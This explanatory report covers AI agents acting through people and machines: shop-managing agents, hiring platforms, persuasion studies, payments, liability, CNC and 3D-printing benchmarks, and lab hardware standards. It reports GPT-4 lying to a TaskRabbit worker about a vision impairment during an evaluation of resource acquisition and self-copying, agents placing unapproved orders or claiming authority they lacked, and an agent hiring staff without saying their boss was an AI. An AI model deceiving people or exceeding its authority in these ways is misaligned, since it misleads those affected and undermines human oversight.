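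Retrying can also cause harm. If the supplier accepts an order but its reply gets lost, the harness records a failure, and a second attempt buys a second valve. Setting a thermostat to 21 degrees twice has the same result as setting it once, a property programmers call *idempotency*. Placing an order doesn't have this property unless someone builds it in, for example by giving each order a unique reference so that the supplier can ignore a repeat. According to TinyFish, the US National Security Agency noted in guidance in May 2026 that MCP doesn't directly enforce idempotency. OpenAI advises developers to instruct the model to limit its retries and not to repeat calls that have already succeeded.

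Many companies avoid long unsupervised tasks instead. In a 2025 survey by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, which Stein cites, 68% of those who had deployed agents limited how long they ran, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person stepped in. If each step is 99% reliable, about 10% of ten-step runs would contain a mistake when the person checked them.

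## People as intermediaries: requests, payments and hired work

In those companies, a person checks the agent's work. People also do work for agents. They may follow an agent's advice, do it a favour, take a paid job from it, or carry out its instructions because their employer has told them to.

### What the person knows

How much a person understands about an AI system's request matters both morally and practically. Suppose an AI agent acting for a tenant whose room is cold asks the caretaker to turn up the boiler. If the message says that an AI system wrote it and that the tenant is cold, the caretaker can judge the request on its merits and decide whether to agree, refuse, or bring an electric heater instead.

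A caretaker might receive a message stating only that an automated system requests a boiler temperature of 70 degrees. They can refuse, but without knowing the reason for the request, they can't suggest a better solution or notice that the purpose is a bad one. The less of a job people see, the harder it is for them to judge its purpose. A courier who carries one sealed box for an AI agent, for example, learns almost nothing about the plan it belongs to.

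An agent could also sign the message with the name of an invented neighbour who has a sick baby. The caretaker then agrees to help someone who doesn't exist, and so hasn't really consented to what is happening. The lie might also be discovered if the caretaker knocks on the neighbour's door.

A caretaker may also ask a chatbot how to set the boiler and follow its answer without noticing how much it shaped the decision. The answer isn't a request, so the caretaker has nothing to refuse. The caretaker will remember the decision as their own, whether the answer was good, mistaken, or slanted by whoever built the chatbot.

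### Events that people attended

In May 2025, four AI agents set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. They belonged to the AI Village, a public experiment in which each agent has its own computer and internet access, and visitors can join the agents' group chat. Twenty-three people came to the event in San Francisco's Dolores Park on 18 June. AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event* reports that the agents wrote the story, made the slides and sign-up form, and advertised the event on Twitter. They also recruited a volunteer, Larissa Schiavo, who read the slides aloud while the audience voted on the plot.

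People did much of the organising too. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* records that the agents spent weeks looking for a venue, with a budget one of them had made up, until a staff member told them to pick a public park. Visitors taught them to paste links correctly, because the ones they had shared led nowhere. The agents also spent four days searching for a list of 93 contacts that never existed. They couldn't make phone calls, and text-message verification and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out software) stopped them from opening some of the accounts they wanted.

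The people in the park knew that AI agents had invited them, and why. That was probably the attraction for many of them, so the turnout is weak evidence that people would go out of their way for an agent with a duller request. While the agents were trying to order pizza for the group, strangers nearby offered their leftover pizzas. An attendee later confirmed that this was a coincidence, but an observer could easily have given the agents credit for it.

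A technology meetup took place in a Manchester hotel on 1 April 2026. Its web page, OpenClaw Manchester (2026), credits the organising entirely to an agent called Gaskell, but the news site Semafor described a team of seven agents overseen by three people. One agent placed a £1,426 catering order without approval and then lost its access to email.

On 31 October 2024, thousands of people gathered in central Dublin for a Halloween parade that did not exist, CBS News reported. They had seen or heard of a listing on a website about Halloween events. Euronews (2024) described the site as a producer of AI-generated news and said the listing had spread through search engines to other news sites and social media. The crowd disrupted two tram lines, and the police asked people to go home. According to The Irish Post, the site's owner said that it was not a scam and that human writers worked on the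 site alongside AI, so it is unclear how much of the listing a model wrote.

*How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites both the park event and the Dublin parade as early examples of AI systems physically coordinating people. The description fits the park event better, because no agent was pursuing a goal in the parade case. A business published a false page, and search engines and social media spread it to a large audience. The parade is still an example of unnoticed influence, since people acted on a text that software had probably helped to write and had no reason to wonder where it came from.

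### Shops with an AI manager

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the messaging service Slack. It could also write messages asking for physical help, and Andon Labs staff restocked the shop. Andon Labs also acted as the wholesaler, but Anthropic did not tell the model this.

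The shop lost money. Claudius sold tungsten cubes for less than they had cost, let customers talk it into discounts, and for a time told them to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also described a conversation with a non-existent Andon Labs employee called Sarah, and later promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic's employees knew it couldn't do this, but a stranger who received the same promise by email might have believed it and waited in for the delivery, even though nobody had planned to deceive them.

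Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that newer models and better tools largely ended the loss-making weeks in the second phase of the trial. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Claudius still exceeded its authority. After a report of shoplifting, it offered an employee a job as security officer for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. The offer stood until a colleague pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone. People still delivered the goods and stocked the shelves.

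In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a full-sized shop in San Francisco. It gave Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, $100,000 and a corporate credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna advertised jobs online, interviewed applicants and hired two of them. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna did not tell them up front that their only boss would be an AI. One of them, Felix Johnson, asked during the hiring process whether he would ever speak to a human, and Luna said no. Andon Labs' founders signed the lease and helped with permits.

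Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, citing a *New York Times* article, reports that the shop was down $62,000 after four months. The rent of $7,500 a month would account for almost half of that if it comes out of Luna's budget. Luna approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop without staff and forced it to close. Kaia Rivera, an employee, said, "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation."

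In August, the AI store manager Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had lost track of its own lateness policy and had to be reminded of it first, according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market Andon Labs. The company benefits from the publicity, so its anecdotes deserve some caution, although the worker did lose the job.

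Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona hires staff and manages the stock, and baristas make the coffee. By early May, the café had made more than $5,700 in sales in about three weeks, and less than $5,000 of its original budget remained, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the company's account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, which a kitchen robot might have done, but the staff replied that the eggs would probably explode.

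The staff in these trials have a reason to cooperate that has little to do with the agent. Andon Labs employs the San Francisco workers and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026). People will evidently take instructions from an AI manager when a company employs them and guarantees their pay. An agent without such a company would have to find workers and earn their trust by itself.

### Hiring strangers

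The best-known attempt to have a model recruit a stranger took place before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI's system card for the model, a report on its risks, describes tests by the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. The researchers tested whether GPT-4 could acquire resources and copy itself to other computers. One of the smaller tasks was to get help with a CAPTCHA from a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. The model couldn't operate a browser, so a researcher did that and passed on the messages.

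GPT-4 wrote the messages. The worker asked it, half joking, whether it was a robot that couldn't solve the puzzle. The researchers had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer. The model came up with the lie, but it did not find the website or decide on its own to hire someone. The researchers found it ineffective at the larger task of acquiring resources and copying itself.

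Agents can now hire people without a researcher operating the website for them. RentAHuman, launched in February 2026, lets agents search for people through MCP or a similar interface. According to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*, agents pay once the job is done, using stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value. Semafor reported more than 11,000 job ads, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour. An agent helping to run a convention detected that the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more.

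It is less clear how much work gets done. Landes's *Rent-a-Human* reports that the site claimed more than 70,000 registered people, but researchers could see only 83 profiles. A $40 job to collect a parcel attracted 30 applicants and remained undone. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing. Both accounts seem to date from the site's first weeks. Becher's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* (2026) reports that the site had hundreds of thousands of workers by March. The company's profile at its investor Y Combinator mentions an AI-managed laundromat and data collection for robotics companies. None of these figures shows how many jobs were completed.

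People who take work on this site know that the client may be an AI, but a short ad may not explain why the client wants pigeons counted. Semafor hopes that no ad asks anyone to "synthesize viral DNA". A worker would probably recognise that request as dangerous, but would find it much harder to recognise an innocuous errand that is part of a dangerous project. A workshop that makes a metal part to order faces the same difficulty.

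### Persuading people to give money

An AI agent that can't pay people to do something has to persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had collected more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. Participants in a paid online survey had a text conversation, typically about ten minutes long, with either the model or a canvasser. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Afterwards, everyone could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

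Compared with the control group, people who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who had talked to the model gave 21.3 pence more. The model increased both the share of people who donated and the size of their donations.

A model can persuade strangers to donate real money, and can do it better than professional canvassers using the same text chat. But the canvassers had to work in text, and face-to-face conversation might suit them better. In the researchers' experiments on political opinions, the model's advantage over elite debaters disappeared when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. The money was a small sum the donors had just received, and it went to a well-known charity. When the researchers offered the donors a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the model nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what the donors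 gave.

These donors knew the purpose of the request, but the researchers had not told them whether a person or an AI was making it. In the experiments on opinions, people were also poor at spotting falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had made things up had almost no correlation with the share of inaccurate claims in the conversation. Someone who follows a chatbot's bad advice is therefore unlikely to notice at the time that it is bad.

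Changing someone's mind is also different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. In two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so the models were mostly prompting sympathisers to do something easy.

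Neither study tested an inconvenient, risky or illegal request, and both paid people to take part in the conversation. The petition study suggests that getting people's attention may be the main obstacle. The agents in San Francisco had this problem too. They had weeks to advertise a free event in a large city, and 23 people came.

### Access to money

Claudius could find suppliers and compare their prices, but in the second phase Anthropic gave it no way to pay, so a person had to check every purchase. Luna has a card, which Andon Labs had to provide because banks and card companies must identify their customers and an AI system has no passport or company registration. An agent's money is therefore usually in an account that belongs to a person or a business. The owner can set a spending limit, restrict the card to certain kinds of shop, or cancel it.

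Cryptocurrency is the main exception, because anyone, or any program, can create a wallet without showing identification. But the wallet starts out empty, so an agent still needs someone to send it funds or pay it for work. Exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money generally do check identities.

Card payments were designed for people who look at a total and press a button. If an agent presses the button, the shop can't tell whether the cardholder agreed to the purchase. In 2025 several companies published protocols to deal with this. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the user digitally signs a statement of what the agent may buy and on what terms, and the shop and the card company can verify the signature. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, gives the shop a token that works only for that shop and up to a set amount, so the agent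 never handles the card number. Coinbase's x402 is meant for purchases by software. The server responds to a request with a price, and the agent's harness pays in stablecoins and repeats the request.

These protocols can establish that a user authorised a purchase of up to £50, but not whether the purchase was sensible. An order for 120 eggs would fall within most spending limits. The protocols also cover only payments that go through them. The Manchester agent placed a catering order for £1,426, and taking away a card would not have prevented this if the caterer was willing to send an invoice.

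### Who is legally answerable

An AI system is not a legal person, so it can't owe money to a caterer it hires or be sued for the debt. Any claim would be against the people or company that ran the agent. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, provides that software can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. So a business that lets an agent place orders can't reject them just because no employee checked them.

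In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to compensate him. The same reasoning is one practical argument for Andon Labs' arrangement, in which the workers have a contract with a company and can take it to court if Luna fails to pay them.

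Criminal law depends more on what each person knew. Someone who knowingly commits a crime for an agent is as guilty as if a person had asked. Someone the agent deceived may lack the necessary intent, and courts then usually hold responsible whoever used them as an unwitting instrument. Courts can do this if a person told the agent to lie. If the model made up the lie, as GPT-4 did when it claimed to have a vision impairment, there may be nobody with a guilty mind, and the victim would have to argue that the developer or the operator was negligent.

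## CNC mills and 3D printers: from a design file to a made object

A workshop that takes a job from an AI agent may do much of the work with machines that follow instructions in a file. A *CNC mill* (computer numerical control) cuts away material by moving a spinning cutter through a block of metal, plastic or wood along a programmed path. A *3D printer* builds an object in layers. The most common kind melts a plastic thread, called filament, and lays it down through a nozzle.

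Most CNC mills and 3D printers follow *G-code*, a list of short text instructions for moving to a given point at a given speed. A language model can write such text, but making an object also involves several steps before the G-code, and someone has to prepare the machine.

Suppose the caretaker needs an L-shaped aluminium bracket to hold up a heating pipe. Each leg is 40 mm long, 30 mm wide and 5 mm thick, and has one screw hole. In a workshop with a mill and no robots, a language model and a person could divide the work like this:

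| Step | What a model can do | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Ask about the load and the screws | Measure the pipe and the wall |
| CAD file | Write code that draws the bracket | Check that it will fit |
| Toolpath | Choose the cutters, speeds and order of cuts | Approve the plan |
| G-code | Write it, or leave it to other software | Look through a simulation |
| Machine set-up | List the cutters and suggest how to hold the block | Clamp the block, load the cutters, set the zero point |
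| Run | Answer questions about the machine's data | Start the machine and watch it |
| Inspection | Compare measurements with the design | Take out the bracket, file the edges, measure it |

### Drawing the bracket

*Computer-aided design* (CAD) software stores the exact shape of a part in a file. A language model can create such a file by writing a short program. For an L-shaped part with two holes, the program draws an L, stretches it to a width of 30 mm and removes two cylinders to make the holes. The CAD software runs the program and saves the result.

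Researchers often grade such files by overlap, which is the volume shared by the result and the correct shape, divided by the total volume the two cover. A perfect copy scores 1. According to *CADMAGEDDON* (2026), leading general-purpose models that receive images and can run Python code score up to 0.963 on BenchCAD, a large collection of test parts. Real industrial parts are much harder. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RealCADBench*, gave models text descriptions, engineering drawings, photographs and rendered images of factory components. The frontier models' programs ran between 57% and 81% of the time, and the overlap was between 0.28 and 0.54. A photograph doesn't show the back of a part or give its dimensions, so missing information probably explains some of the gap.

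A part can also score high on overlap when a feature is missing. The caretaker's bracket would still score about 0.99 without one of its holes, because the hole makes up less than 1% of the volume. In *GOPR-CAD*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore checked whether the structure of each part was right. In their system, the language model picks from ready-made CAD operations, and ordinary software turns these choices into a file. The system got the structure right for 82.7% of 300 standard mechanical parts.

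### Planning the cuts

The mill needs a *toolpath*, the exact route of the cutter. On a basic mill the cutter reaches the block only from above, so a hole in the side of the bracket means stopping the machine, turning the block and clamping it again. Whoever plans the job has to choose these set-ups, the cutters and the order of the cuts.

*MillBill* (2026) compared two ways of having AI do this planning. In the first, agents based on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 received the CAD files of 100 parts and wrote the G-code themselves, with a budget of $2 per part. In simulated cutting, an average of 94.3% of a part's surface ended up within 0.1 mm of the design with GPT-6 Astra, and 83.0% with Opus 5.5. The agents mainly made mistakes in set-ups where the cutter approached from the side and in allowing for the size of the tool.

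In the second system, a much smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, only revised a standard plan of operations, cutters and speeds. Ordinary software calculated the toolpath, simulated the cut and reported any errors back to the model, for up to three attempts. This system averaged 97.4%. When the same model wrote the G-code itself, it scored 7.9% on the 82 parts it completed, less than the 10.6% that the uncut blocks would have scored.

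Most of this result comes from the ordinary software, which reached 97.0% without a language model. The comparison is also a little unfair to the frontier agents, because they got no feedback on their programs. After a single attempt, MillBill reached 95.6%, not far ahead of GPT-6 Astra. With a stricter tolerance of 0.05 mm, GPT-6 Astra did slightly better.

A high percentage doesn't guarantee a usable part, since the remaining 3% of the surface may be the inside of a screw hole. The researchers didn't cut any metal, and their simulation left out the clamps, vibration, wear, and the slight bending of the cutter. The 100 parts needed 430 set-ups, so at a real mill a person would have to clamp each part about four times. When the researchers allowed only one set-up per part, the score fell to 66.4%.

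Commercial versions of this software are already in use. Tech.eu's *CloudNC lands $20M to expand its AI software for precision manufacturing* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 machine shops use CloudNC's CAM Assist, which proposes toolpaths to skilled operators. *Limitless Labs Raises $20 Million in Series A Funding for Agentic CAD* describes a competing agent that works inside existing software. The company thinks the agent can halve the work. Both companies market their products as help for machinists, who stay in charge of the job.

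### Five lines of G-code

The first cut across the top of the block, with a cutter 10 mm wide, might look like this:

| G-code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `G21 G90` | Use millimetres, and read coordinates as positions |
| `M3 S8000` | Spin the cutter clockwise at 8,000 revolutions a minute |
| `G0 X-10 Y15 Z5` | Move quickly to a point beside the block and 5 mm above its top |
| `G1 Z-2 F200` | Move down to 2 mm below the top, at 200 mm a minute |
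| `G1 X50 F800` | Cut straight across to the far side, at 800 mm a minute |

The number after F is the *feed rate*, the speed at which the cutter moves through the material. It depends on how thick a slice each cutting edge should take. If the cutter has two edges and each should take 0.05 mm of aluminium per turn, the sum is:

8,000 revolutions a minute × 2 cutting edges × 0.05 mm per edge = 800 mm a minute

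With one zero too many, the last line would read F8000, and each edge would have to cut a slice 0.5 mm thick. That can snap the cutter or tear the block out of the vice. The machine's own limit may not prevent this, since the mill in the *MillBill* study allows feeds of up to 10,000 mm a minute. A simulation that only checks the shape won't catch the error, because the cutter follows the same path at both speeds. The harness has to calculate the slice thickness from the feed and check it. *MillBill* keeps this thickness between 0.005 and 0.25 mm in its standard plans for most milling cutters, but the language model can then change the feed to anything up to the machine's limit.

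A feed rate ten times too low has a less dramatic effect. At F80, the pass takes 45 seconds instead of 4.5, and the tool's edges tend to rub the material instead of cutting it, which wears them out.

Language models have made worse numerical mistakes than this. *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models* (Hoang, Gorsich and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommended an 8 mm drill for a quarter-inch screw thread. The screw is only 6.35 mm across, so it would drop through the hole. To prevent such mistakes, the researchers had the model look up facts extracted from machining handbooks and data sheets. On 155 questions from industry, a small model with this help was as accurate as GPT-4o. They also describe an earlier test in which GPT-4 could write G-code for little more than simple drilling, far less than the agents in the MillBill study could do.

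### At the machine

Before the run, someone has to find a block of the right aluminium, clamp it and fit the cutters. Many machines can change cutters automatically, but a person has to load the changer first. Woodshop News' *Beyond basic panel processing* describes woodworking machines that hold between 8 and 12 tools, while the planning software in the MillBill study could choose from 75 tools.

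The person also has to tell the machine where the block is. In the five lines above, Z0 means the top of the block only because someone has touched the cutter to it and stored that height. If they store a height 10 mm too low, the G-code is still correct, but the cutter will cut across the block 12 mm deep instead of 2 mm. *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* (2026) warns that a correct toolpath can also cause a collision if someone later moves a clamp or puts in a larger block, so it calls for a separate mathematical check before the machine starts.

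During the run, a model can help by reading the machine's data. Hoang and colleagues describe ChatCNC, a system that answers operators' questions, such as how hard the cutter's motor was working at 9:32. It answered 93.3% of complex questions correctly, and failed when its database lacked the information. ChatCNC uses perception tools, so it can report an overloaded motor, but the operator has to stop the machine.

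Afterwards someone takes the bracket out, clears away the chips (about three quarters of the original block), files the edges and measures the result. Woodshop News reports that unloading and cleaning add several minutes to each cycle when a machine cuts full sheets, though large factories use conveyors for this. Robots can also load and unload machines. A contributor to *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, a LessWrong forum discussion, describes a former employer whose robotic cells cut, cleaned and measured parts. The cells often ran for more than six hours without a person, but after more than a decade of work on full automation the company still needed people.

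A common interface, such as Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard, may make it easier to send jobs to a mill, but a person or machine still has to clamp the block of material in place.

### The same bracket on a printer

For a printer, a program called a *slicer* replaces toolpath planning. It cuts the CAD file into thin horizontal layers and writes G-code that traces each one. If the bracket is 40 mm tall and each layer is 0.2 mm thick, the printer lays down 200 layers.

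A 3D printer needs much less preparation than a mill because there is no block to clamp and usually only one tool. AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, describes a system in which the user types a description and Claude writes code for the shape. Other software then slices the shape into layers, sends it to the printer and starts the print, with no manual steps in between. The system gives Claude rules that prevent common failures. For example, walls must be at least 1.6 mm thick, and every object needs a flat base. A person still has to load the filament beforehand, and usually has to remove the finished object before the next print can start.

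Mistakes are also less serious. A print that comes loose on layer 50 may turn into a tangle of plastic, and the caretaker loses some filament and perhaps an hour or two. An error that shows up only in use can be more serious. PLA, a very common printing plastic, softens at around 60 °C, so a PLA bracket could look perfect and then sag under a hot pipe.

The model can also help choose the slicer's settings. *Programming Manufacturing Robots with Imperfect AI* (2026) found that settings suggested directly by ChatGPT left part of one object unsupported, so it curled, and left strings of plastic across another. The researchers got better results by having a language model guide an automatic search for good settings. When the model could suggest two changes at a time, its guidance scored as well as handwritten rules on the researchers' own software. *AgentsCAD* (2026) changes the design before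 it reaches the slicer. One agent suggests a better orientation or shape for printing, and a second checks the suggestion.

Checking the finished G-code is hard for a language model. As *LLM-ADAM* (2026) points out, a single model would have to read a very long file, find the important settings, know their safe ranges, compare the numbers and decide which differences matter. The paper splits these jobs into separate stages, some of which use ordinary software.

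### Printing, testing and trying again

An agent can improve the printer settings it chooses if someone tests the printed parts and gives it the results. Pak, Alvarado and Barati Farimani (2026), in *AI Agentic Selective Laser Sintering Process Optimization*, did this with a machine that makes parts from nylon powder. In *selective laser sintering*, the machine repeatedly spreads a thin layer of powder and fuses the part's cross-section with a laser. The grains don't join properly if the laser delivers too little energy, and too much heat can warp the part.

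The researchers connected Claude Fable to the machine through MCP. The model could look up material data and earlier test results, choose the laser energy and temperature for the next build, and adjust some settings during the build. A user could see the proposed settings and the model's reasons before starting a build. The machine then printed a batch of test bars and cooled overnight. The researchers dug the bars out of the powder, cleaned them, and pulled and bent them in a testing machine.

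With a nylon powder called PA11 Onyx, the stiffness of the agent's best bar fell from 934 megapascals (MPa) in the first batch to 827 in the second, then rose to 1,323 and 1,571, close to the 1,680 on the manufacturer's data sheet. Strength reached only 36.3 MPa, against 55 on the data sheet. The powder works best in nitrogen, which may explain some of the shortfall. With a blend of two other nylons, the strength of the best bar rose from 14.4 to 44.4 MPa over three batches.

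These figures somewhat overstate the system's performance, because they describe only the best bar in each batch. Bars from one side of the machine were consistently weaker, probably because the heating was uneven, and one broke before the researchers could test it. The agent also had data from more than a dozen earlier batches of another powder, which the researchers had tuned by hand. Nobody tuned PA11 Onyx or the blend by hand for comparison, so the study can't show whether the agent was faster than an expert. It does show a language model using measurements of real objects to make better ones, with people handling every step between printing and testing.

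Some of the same researchers printed the bodies of four hobby rockets that they had designed with the help of an agent. *Rocketsmith* (Pak, Barkley and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four flew stably on 3 May 2026. Two landed in reusable condition, one broke apart when its parachute opened late, and one crashed because its parachute never came out. The two rockets that carried altimeters reached 80% and 84% of their predicted heights. People designed some of the parts, did the final slicing, filled cracks with epoxy and assembled the rockets. The rocket that performed best also had the most human involvement.

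### Ordering a part online

Making a part doesn't require owning a machine. Online manufacturing services accept a CAD file, quote a price and ship the finished part. Xometry's *Manufacturing on Demand* advertises more than 70 materials, over 20 processes and a network of over 10,000 manufacturers. The company offers machined parts within days.

An agent can order a part this way without doing any physical work. It needs a file, a delivery address and a way to pay, and machinists at the service clamp the block and set the zero point. An agent that can operate a browser can already fill in an upload form. More direct connections are being developed. Fractory, another manufacturing service, is building an MCP server and has opened a waiting list. Autodesk's *COOLORANGE brings ERP context to manufacturing design* (2026) describes a connector that lets an AI assistant check a company's stock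 of parts and, with approval, start a purchase request.

Manufacturing services check orders mainly to see whether they can make the part. According to Autodesk, Xometry's add-in for the design program Fusion 360 examines the part's geometry, points out features that would be hard to make and calculates a price. It might flag a hole that is too deep for any drill, but it can't detect that a bracket is too weak for the pipe it has to hold.

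Xometry's quality certificates and its registration under ITAR, the US rules on exporting military equipment, don't require anyone to ask what an ordinary bracket is for. The certificates concern how the company works, and ITAR restricts who may receive certain military parts and their designs. A machinist who sees a drawing of one part can tell little about how it will be used.

### How general are these machines?

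Mills and printers can make a wide variety of shapes, and switching from a bracket to a gear may take only a new file and another piece of material. The parts in the MillBill study were made of seven materials, including steel, titanium and a hard plastic. This range does not show that an AI system connected to these machines could manufacture almost anything.

Precision is one limit on what these machines can make. Hoang and colleagues note that aerospace and energy companies routinely require parts accurate to within 0.005 mm, twenty times stricter than the 0.1 mm tolerance in the main MillBill test. Good mills and skilled machinists can work much more finely than 0.1 mm, but at that level the machine's heat and the cutter's wear start to affect accuracy, and the MillBill simulation doesn't model either. Shape is another limit, because a straight cutter can't reach a curved channel inside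 a block. A printer can make one, but usually in a weaker material, and the sintering machine's manufacturer recommends mainly plastics that melt at about 200 °C.

Many products also contain parts that neither machine can make. The rocket project had to buy motors, parachutes and steel eyebolts for its rockets. Its largest printer was built from a kit, with aluminium rails, rubber belts and circuit boards. A printer can make some of the plastic parts for another printer, but not its motors or computer chips, which come from factories with very different equipment.

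Assembly is a further obstacle, and it starts with the design. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LMBuild*, tested 30 AI systems on 200 objects with several parts, from toys to laboratory instruments. Each agent received the name of an object and a picture. It had to choose or create the parts, put them together on screen, and specify the joints, the materials and the order of assembly. The best models did well on appearance and on avoiding parts that collide. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 95.9 out of 100 for the latter. But when a simulation tested whether the objects would work, the highest score in the full results was 22.1, from Claude Opus 5. (The paper's text puts the best scores in the mid-30s, which doesn't match.)

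In a typical case, a wheelchair looks right but its wheels don't turn. Three rounds of inspection and revision improved the overall results by only about 2%. Telling the models which parts the object needed and how they should move raised the simulation score by 12 points on average, so the very short instructions caused some of the failures. Liu and colleagues didn't build any of the objects, and real assembly would add problems such as tight fits and stripped screws. The caretaker's bracket avoids nearly all of these problems because it is a single piece with no moving parts.

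Finally, general-purpose machines are slow. *Toward deep automation* compares a robot with a simple device that makes only one motion. If the device costs a hundredth as much and works ten times as fast, it does a thousand times as much work for the same money. Factories therefore tend to use long chains of specialised machines. Chris Anderson predicted in his book *Makers* that 3D printing would help bring about a new industrial revolution. In *Prompt-to-Print*, he concedes that he was wrong and that for years printing remained little more than a useful way to make prototypes. The caretaker's mill or printer is ideal for making a single bracket, but a factory that needed a million would stamp them from sheet metal, perhaps one a second.

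## Laboratory instruments and shared standards for hardware

Even a routine biology experiment usually needs several machines, often from different manufacturers. A *liquid handler* transfers measured drops between small containers. A robotic arm carries a *plate*, a plastic tray with dozens or hundreds of tiny wells, to the next machine. A *plate reader* shines light through each well and measures how much gets through. Someone has to connect an agent to all three machines before it can run the whole experiment.

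### Why instruments are hard to connect

Most mills and 3D printers accept G-code, but laboratory instruments have no equally widespread language. *Model Hardware Standard*, a summary by the software company noze of the first trials of Anthropic's hardware standard, describes three machines at Carnegie Mellon University. The robotic arm's software watches a folder for job files. The liquid handler takes commands only from scripts on a Windows computer. The plate reader has no interface for other programs, so someone normally has to click buttons on a screen. A program that uses all three needs a separate connection for each, and replacing a machine means writing a new connection.

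Connecting laboratory instruments takes more work as the number of devices grows. At HHMI Janelia, a research campus in Virginia, the neuroscientist Virginie Ruetten had to start programs from seven companies in a fixed order to use one microscope set-up, and adding a camera took days. *LAP* (2026), which proposes a protocol for connecting agents to instruments, discusses an alternative from the chemist Andrew Cooper, who has robots operate unmodified equipment. This approach requires a driver for the robot but not for each instrument.

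Even a good connection doesn't supply the knowledge needed to use an instrument well. Mint's *Anthropic’s new AI system lets lab machines talk to each other* relays remarks made to *Nature* by Cristian Ponce, who runs the laboratory automation company Tetsuwan Scientific. He said that a robot needs very specific instructions for moving liquid, such as how thick the liquid is, how fast to draw it up and where to put the tip. Much of this information is in paper manuals or in the heads of the people who run the machines.

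### Inside the Model Hardware Standard

Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard (MHS) addresses both problems with a shared form of driver. It grew out of a method that Arco Bast, a researcher at Janelia, developed for keeping the state of an entire microscope set-up in one place in computer memory, where any program can read it.

Suppose a laboratory wants an agent to use a heating block, a small device that keeps tubes of liquid warm. Someone first writes an MHS driver for it, perhaps with an agent's help. The driver accepts simple read and write commands and translates them for the manufacturer's software. It also makes the block *discoverable*, meaning that agents and other devices on the network can find it and get a description of it in a standard format.

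The person who knows the block best then adds *tags*, notes in ordinary language about things that the code doesn't show. They can write these themselves or answer questions from an agent that interviews them. From the tags, the driver generates a reference file for the agent. For the heating block, the parts might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Read command | Get temperature |
| Write command | Set temperature |
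| Tag | "Takes ten minutes to warm up. Our samples spoil above 45 °C." |
| Reference file | Measures and sets temperature; enforced maximum 45 °C |

The agent can control the block through an MCP tool call, a typed command or a program. A program can combine commands for several devices, such as by waiting until the block reaches 37 °C and then starting the robotic arm.

If the agent tries to set the block to 60 °C, the driver should reject the command. Unlike a limit in the model's prompt, which the model has to follow, a limit in the driver works even when the model makes a mistake. But someone still has to set the limit correctly. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a shared driver can't infer accurate limits or guarantee that the tags are complete. If the person types 54 instead of 45, the driver will enforce the wrong number. Limits on single devices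 may also miss dangerous combinations, as when a robotic arm and a liquid handler each stay within their own range but collide.

Read commands also need some care, because a command labelled "read" may change something, much as a GET request can. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, a blog post about the trials, notes that a measurement can use up material or expose a sample to damaging light.

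### Why the agent often writes a script

An agent can operate an instrument one command at a time, but the model has to process each result before sending the next command, which takes too long for some equipment. The work is also harder to repeat, because the model may choose different commands on the next run.

Agents can write a fixed program to run an instrument instead of controlling each step themselves. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude adjusted a laser, looked at the beam through a camera, and repeated this until it had worked out how each adjustment moved the beam. It then wrote a script that aligned the laser with a single command and no further input from the model.

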